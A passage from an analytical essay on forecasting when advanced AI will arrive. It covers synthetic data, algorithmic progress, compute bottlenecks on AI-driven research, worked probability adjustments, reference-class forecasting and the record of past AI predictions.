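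Microsoft's phi-4, from late 2024, is a better guide to what careful use of synthetic data can achieve. Most of its training data was synthetic text, much of it generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. With only 14 billion weights, it beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. But GPT-4o was itself trained on human text, so this method concentrates and reorganises what a stronger model has already learned.

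Practice environments, which are sets of tasks paired with a program that checks the answers, can go further. The model tries each task many times, and training makes attempts like the ones that pass more likely. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a language model this way without showing it any worked solutions by people. The model's accuracy on a demanding American mathematics contest for school students rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent.

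The same principle let AlphaGo improve by playing against itself. It uses computing power to generate data, so where it works, the limit is computing rather than examples, which suits a compute-based forecast. But it requires a quick, reliable check. A program can test a proof, a piece of code or a move in a game in seconds. Nobody has a comparable check for a legal strategy or a hiring decision, whose results may take years to appear. Cotra's long-horizon anchor was an attempt to estimate how much computing this difficulty adds.

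Some fields remain as short of examples as speech recognition was in 1990. Saphra and colleagues point out that machine translation was still impossible for most of the world's 7,000 or so languages. The largest shared robotics dataset of 2023 held about a million recorded attempts at tasks, pooled from 22 kinds of robot, which was far less data than language models had in text. Hooker noted a related problem in 2026: a model's knowledge is essentially fixed once training ends, so AI agents that make a mistake today will repeat it tomorrow. Users generate a vast record of successes and failures every day, but most deployed models do not learn from it as it happens.

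### Where better methods come from

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper, drew on more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance on standard collections of text halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14), roughly a threefold saving each year. It also estimated that extra computing produced 60 to 95 percent of the total improvement over the period, and better methods the rest.

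Those shares assume that computing and methods contribute separately. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that better methods reduced the computing needed by about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small networks with and without the main inventions of the period. These inventions accounted for less than a tenfold saving. Others described in the literature added less than another tenfold, leaving most of the estimated saving unexplained.

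They found much of it by comparing the transformer with the older LSTM network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber invented, this time at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, and extrapolating that advantage to the scale of modern models brought the total they could explain to 6,930-fold. If someone had invented the transformer in 1993 and tried it at a size the CM-5 could train in a few days, it would probably have looked like a modest improvement at best. Part of what people now count as an idea is the knowledge that it works at scale, which they could get only by running it at scale.

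Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points the other way. It lists 36 inventions used to train two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing each took to develop. Among inventions that used significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. But researchers could still have made about half of the 36 if every project had been limited to the computing used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. The computing used to train GPT-2 is very little for a well-funded laboratory in 2025, but it would have taken the CM-5 about a thousand years. Barnett's result therefore does not support the view that the researchers of 1993 lacked only imagination.

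The two findings are compatible if many methods are easy to invent but take a lot of computing to confirm. Companies' spending fits this pattern. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly on research, and that the final training runs for its released models accounted for a minority of the research spending. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

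### Whether AI researchers would run short of chips

The current forecasts with the earliest dates depend on AI doing AI research. A company could soon have the equivalent of a million extra researchers, but they would all have to share the same chips for their experiments.

Economists measure such a trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which is how well one input can stand in for another. Suppose research output depends equally on researchers and on computing for experiments, and the number of researchers rises tenfold while computing stays the same. With an elasticity near zero, every experiment needs both in fixed proportion, so output does not rise. With an elasticity of 2.6, output rises about 4.6-fold, because researchers can think harder about which experiments to run.

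In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity using figures on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A simple model of the data gave an elasticity of about 2.6. When they replaced raw computing with the number of experiments near the size of the current best model that a company could run, the elasticity fell to about zero.

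The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Barnett's list suggests they often can, but Gundlach's comparison suggests they could not for the most valuable discovery of the period. Four companies over ten years also provide very little data, and AI did little of the research at any of them. I would not put much weight on either number, and neither result rules out or guarantees a large speed-up from AI.

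Google DeepMind found that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, which is direct evidence from inside a leading laboratory. People remained involved even where AI was automating parts of the work, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code by then, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. The company's internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate.

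Amdahl's argument explains how both can be true. Suppose writing code takes 40 percent of the time between having an idea and knowing whether it works, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The whole cycle becomes only about 1.6 times faster, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the chips to finish them. Other changes, such as more staff or harder problems, could easily hide a gain of that size.

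In late November Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, gave AI much more credit than the report had. He may have been describing the weeks since the report, or including faster coding, which the report did not count as faster progress. Incentives may also have influenced both statements. Under Google's own safety rules, a finding of strong acceleration would call for stricter precautions, while an executive explaining a run of good products has good reason to talk up the technology behind them. Google DeepMind's computing budget was growing throughout, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of AI's help from that of extra chips from its results alone.

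## How to use this history in a forecast

A compute-based forecast estimates the year when enough computing power will become affordable. The forecaster then has to decide what else could make AI arrive later or sooner than that. Each of the four explanations for the failure of the parallel machines calls for a different correction to the forecast.

### What each explanation changes

If the machines were simply too slow, the method is sound and the forecaster only has to get the computing requirement right. The AI Futures Project's model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had based the computing requirement on tests of how long a coding task AI can finish, but it was unclear what length would be enough. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,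 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added estimates based on how much AI speeds up engineers and on AI companies' revenue. The forecast became only slightly earlier.

Mistakes about the growth rate change a forecast more than mistakes about the compute requirement. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth of effective compute, which counts both extra chips and better methods, at 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra had assumed 3.6-fold. Closing a millionfold gap takes 5.8 years at the faster rate and 10.8 years at the slower one, while a tenfold larger requirement adds less than two years at either rate.

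If earlier machines failed because their hardware and software did not fit together, the forecaster should add a delay only for the case where the winning method needs tools that nobody has built. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that it will need a new kind of chip, which takes four years to produce. The average delay is 1.2 years, but the actual delay will be either zero or four years. The forecast should therefore include both dates, with a 70 percent weight on no delay and 30 percent on a four-year delay.

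If the earlier machines lacked data, the forecaster needs to estimate when enough data will exist as well as when enough computing power will, because cheaper chips do not by themselves produce more examples. Suppose a robot needs a billion recorded attempts to learn housework, people have collected a million, and the collection doubles every year. The data will be ready in ten years, so the forecast should be ten years even if the computing power will be ready in three.

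Cotra made a looser correction of this kind. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes her as expecting her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because data, testing or regulation could delay AI even if the computing was affordable. She expected it to be too pessimistic about dates fifty years away, because people would probably have found another route to AI by then.

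If ideas were missing, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate and should give a wide spread of dates. John McCarthy gave an extreme example in 1977, saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". The spread should extend earlier as well as later, because a good idea can also make AI possible with less computing. Cotra's spread was too narrow on the early side. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AI arriving by the typical date in current forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, a critic whom Astral Codex Ten cites, blamed this partly on her using single values rather than ranges for such things as algorithmic progress.

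### A worked adjustment

Most forecasters will think several of these explanations are partly right, so they need a way to combine them. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.8 chance that enough computing power for some level of AI will exist by a given year. The forecaster also needs the chances that the ideas, data and software will be ready, which depend on whether more computing power leads to them. In a "linked" world it does, because researchers with faster machines find better methods, collect more data and write better tools. In a "separate" world, people have to solve each problem on its own. The forecaster thinks the two worlds are equally likely.

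| | Linked world | Separate world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are ready | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.675 |
| Data is ready | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.775 |
| Software is ready | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.925 |
| All three are ready | 0.857 | 0.216 | 0.537 |

The history supports both the linked world and the separate one. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* supports the linked world by pointing out that many successful methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. Japan's Fifth Generation project resembles the separate world, since it made inference at least a thousand times faster but this did not lead to machine translation.

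The forecast is the 0.8 chance that the computing power will exist times 0.537, or 0.43. Multiplying by the averages for ideas, data and software instead gives 0.8 × 0.675 × 0.775 × 0.925, or 0.39.

The second answer is too low because it treats the three as independent. If the ideas turn out to be ready, the chance that the world is linked rises from 0.5 to 0.70, which raises the chance that the data is ready from 0.775 to 0.85. If the data is also ready, the chance that the software is ready rises from 0.925 to 0.94. The correct probability that all three are ready is therefore 0.675 × 0.85 × 0.94, or 0.54.

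The split between the two worlds affects the answer more than anything else:

| Chance of a linked world | Forecast | Forecast from multiplying averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

By comparison, certainty that the computing power will exist raises the forecast only from 0.43 to 0.54. Better estimates of chip prices therefore matter less than better evidence on whether the other requirements follow computing power. A program can check code or a proof, so a company can use computing power to make its own training examples in those fields. A high probability of a linked world is reasonable there, but it should be lower for robots.

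The example assumes that AI cannot arrive without the expected computing power, but a much more efficient method might make that much power unnecessary. If there is a 0.1 chance of such a method in the cases where the computing power is missing, the forecast rises by 0.02.

### When there are many steps

The gap between 0.43 and 0.39 is small because only three things depend on the split, and it grows quickly as more do. Suppose a forecast has ten steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success in a linked world and 0.5 in a separate one, and the two worlds are equally likely. The chance that all ten steps succeed is 30 percent, but multiplying their average chances gives 4 percent.

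*Multiple stage fallacy* describes an estimate that Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, made in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. At 50 percent each, the last two would have left him a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave him 75 percent. Trump's success in the first four stages was good reason to think that Silver's picture of the race was wrong.

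Yudkowsky calls this way of forecasting "a doomed methodology", which goes too far. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if the forecaster estimates each one assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded. This is hard because the forecaster has to imagine how different the world would then look.

The best-known attempt to do this for AI is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They multiplied ten probabilities, each between 16 and 95 percent, and got 0.4 percent. They admitted that multiplying so many probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but said they had estimated each one assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today, but would also face more risk of war and regulation.

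Their result depends heavily on what they were forecasting. They required AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, which made cheap and capable robots one of the ten steps. They also estimated that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure. This estimate is largely why they gave only a 16 percent chance that AI would cost less than $25 an hour. With Carlsmith's figure, the same method would have given a much higher probability.

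### Past cases as a base rate

Another way to forecast is to ignore a project's details and ask how often similar projects succeeded. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who developed this idea with Amos Tversky, learned its value on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed it would need 18 to 30 months. Its curriculum expert was then asked about similar teams, and said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

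Predicting a project's outcome from those of similar past projects is now called reference-class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, says the group of past projects must be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the one being forecast. He warns that such a group is harder to find for new technologies, and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes.

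The parallel machines make a poor reference class. Eight of the designs were for symbolic AI: NETL, the Connection Machine, IXM2, SNAP, SPACE, DADO, NON-VON and Japan's Parallel Inference Machine. The Connection Machine and IXM2 both grew out of NETL, and SNAP used its method of passing markers. The designers of all eight bet that AI needed faster handling of symbols, so their failures are closer to one result than to eight. They are also a biased selection, because people who want to know why hardware did not produce AI look at hardware that did not. That leaves out chess machines, which did what their builders wanted, and GPUs, which made neural networks practical.

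Laplace's rule of succession shows how much these choices matter. It estimates the chance of success in the next case as:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The added numbers act as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a record of only failures does not give a chance of zero. Here, "success" means that faster hardware led to the AI people wanted from it.

| How the forecaster counts | Successes | Cases | Chance next time |
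|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate designs | 0 | 8 | 10% |
| The eight as one bet on symbolic AI | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Eight designs, chess machines and GPUs | 2 | 10 | 25% |
| One symbolic bet, chess machines and GPUs | 2 | 3 | 60% |

Kahneman advised trying more than one reference class and thinking harder if they disagree (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman*, 2023). A range from 10 to 60 percent is a serious disagreement, so the history is more useful for judging the split between the linked and separate worlds than for supplying a base rate.

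Tom Davidson used a larger set of cases in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He treated each year of AI research as a failed attempt to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that he could not just apply Laplace's rule, because in 1956 the rule would have given a 91 percent chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson instead looked at how long other ambitious technologies and mathematical problems had taken, and chose a far smaller first-year chance of about one in 300.

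Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. He wrote that choosing the reference classes took "highly subjective judgments". Treating each calendar year as one attempt at AGI gave 4 percent, while treating each 1 percent increase in the size of the largest training run as an attempt gave 15 percent. Davidson acknowledged that the method ignores how close researchers seem to be to AGI. That omission matters much more now that AI writes most of Google's production code.

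### The record of dated forecasts

A forecaster could also use past predictions as the reference class, but it is hard to show from the parallel machines that AI forecasts are always too early, because many of the builders never gave a date. Hillis's "Someday, perhaps soon," for example, has no date to check it against. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people often state long-range forecasts too vaguely to be judged.

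In a review of the history of AI predictions for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) looked at a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI and found only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power. He concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for narrow commercial tasks, so its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. The collection is incomplete, since it lacks Solomonoff's 1985 forecast, and 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three small groups of people.

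Some famous failed forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers said the reporter had invented quotations. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what experts thought. About 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years and 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, but the largest group, 42 percent, expected it to take more than 50 years, which looks right today.

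Optimists are probably overrepresented among published predictions. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. A forecaster who discounts every prediction because the published ones were too early may be correcting for a bias in who chose to publish rather than in predictions generally.

Researchers have also made mistakes in analysing the record. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions and concluded that experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error does not affect their other finding, that experts contradict one another.

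### What should change the forecast

Because the split between the two worlds matters most, the most useful evidence is whatever would look different in each.

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs, with the same methods and data, improve less than the scaling laws predict | Later; a linked world is less likely |
| Small experiments stop predicting how large models behave | Later, with a wider spread |
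| A new method wins small tests but runs badly on existing chips | A possible delay for new chips, then perhaps a lower requirement |
| Models keep improving at work that no program can check quickly, such as legal strategy | Earlier; data is less of an obstacle |
| Robots improve quickly with more computing and little new data | Earlier; a linked world is more likely |
| Better methods cut the computing needed faster than the forecaster assumed | Earlier |

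In the worked example, the forecaster might see robots improve in this way and judge this to be three times as likely in a linked world as in a separate one. The chance of a linked world would then rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the forecast from 0.43 to 0.56. An observation three times as likely in a separate world would lower the forecast from 0.43 to 0.30.

A forecaster could have applied the same test around 1990. Faster machines were making chess programs stronger but had brought the Fifth Generation project no closer to machine translation. This was good evidence that more computing power would keep improving chess programs and that rule-based language programs needed something else.

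Dated predictions make such tests easier. The AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario included many measurable predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which suggested later dates than the scenario's. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75 percent.

In November a different measurement changed the project's forecasts much more. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up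 by November below 4 percent. Because the result was so unlikely under the old model, the group was right to change its forecast substantially.

How far it should have moved depends on the measurement. METR said it would not be surprised if the true increase in pace was anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. At the bottom of that range, AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, which is much easier to reconcile with the old model. The estimate also covers only one company, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a month earlier. Similar results at several laboratories would be much stronger evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.
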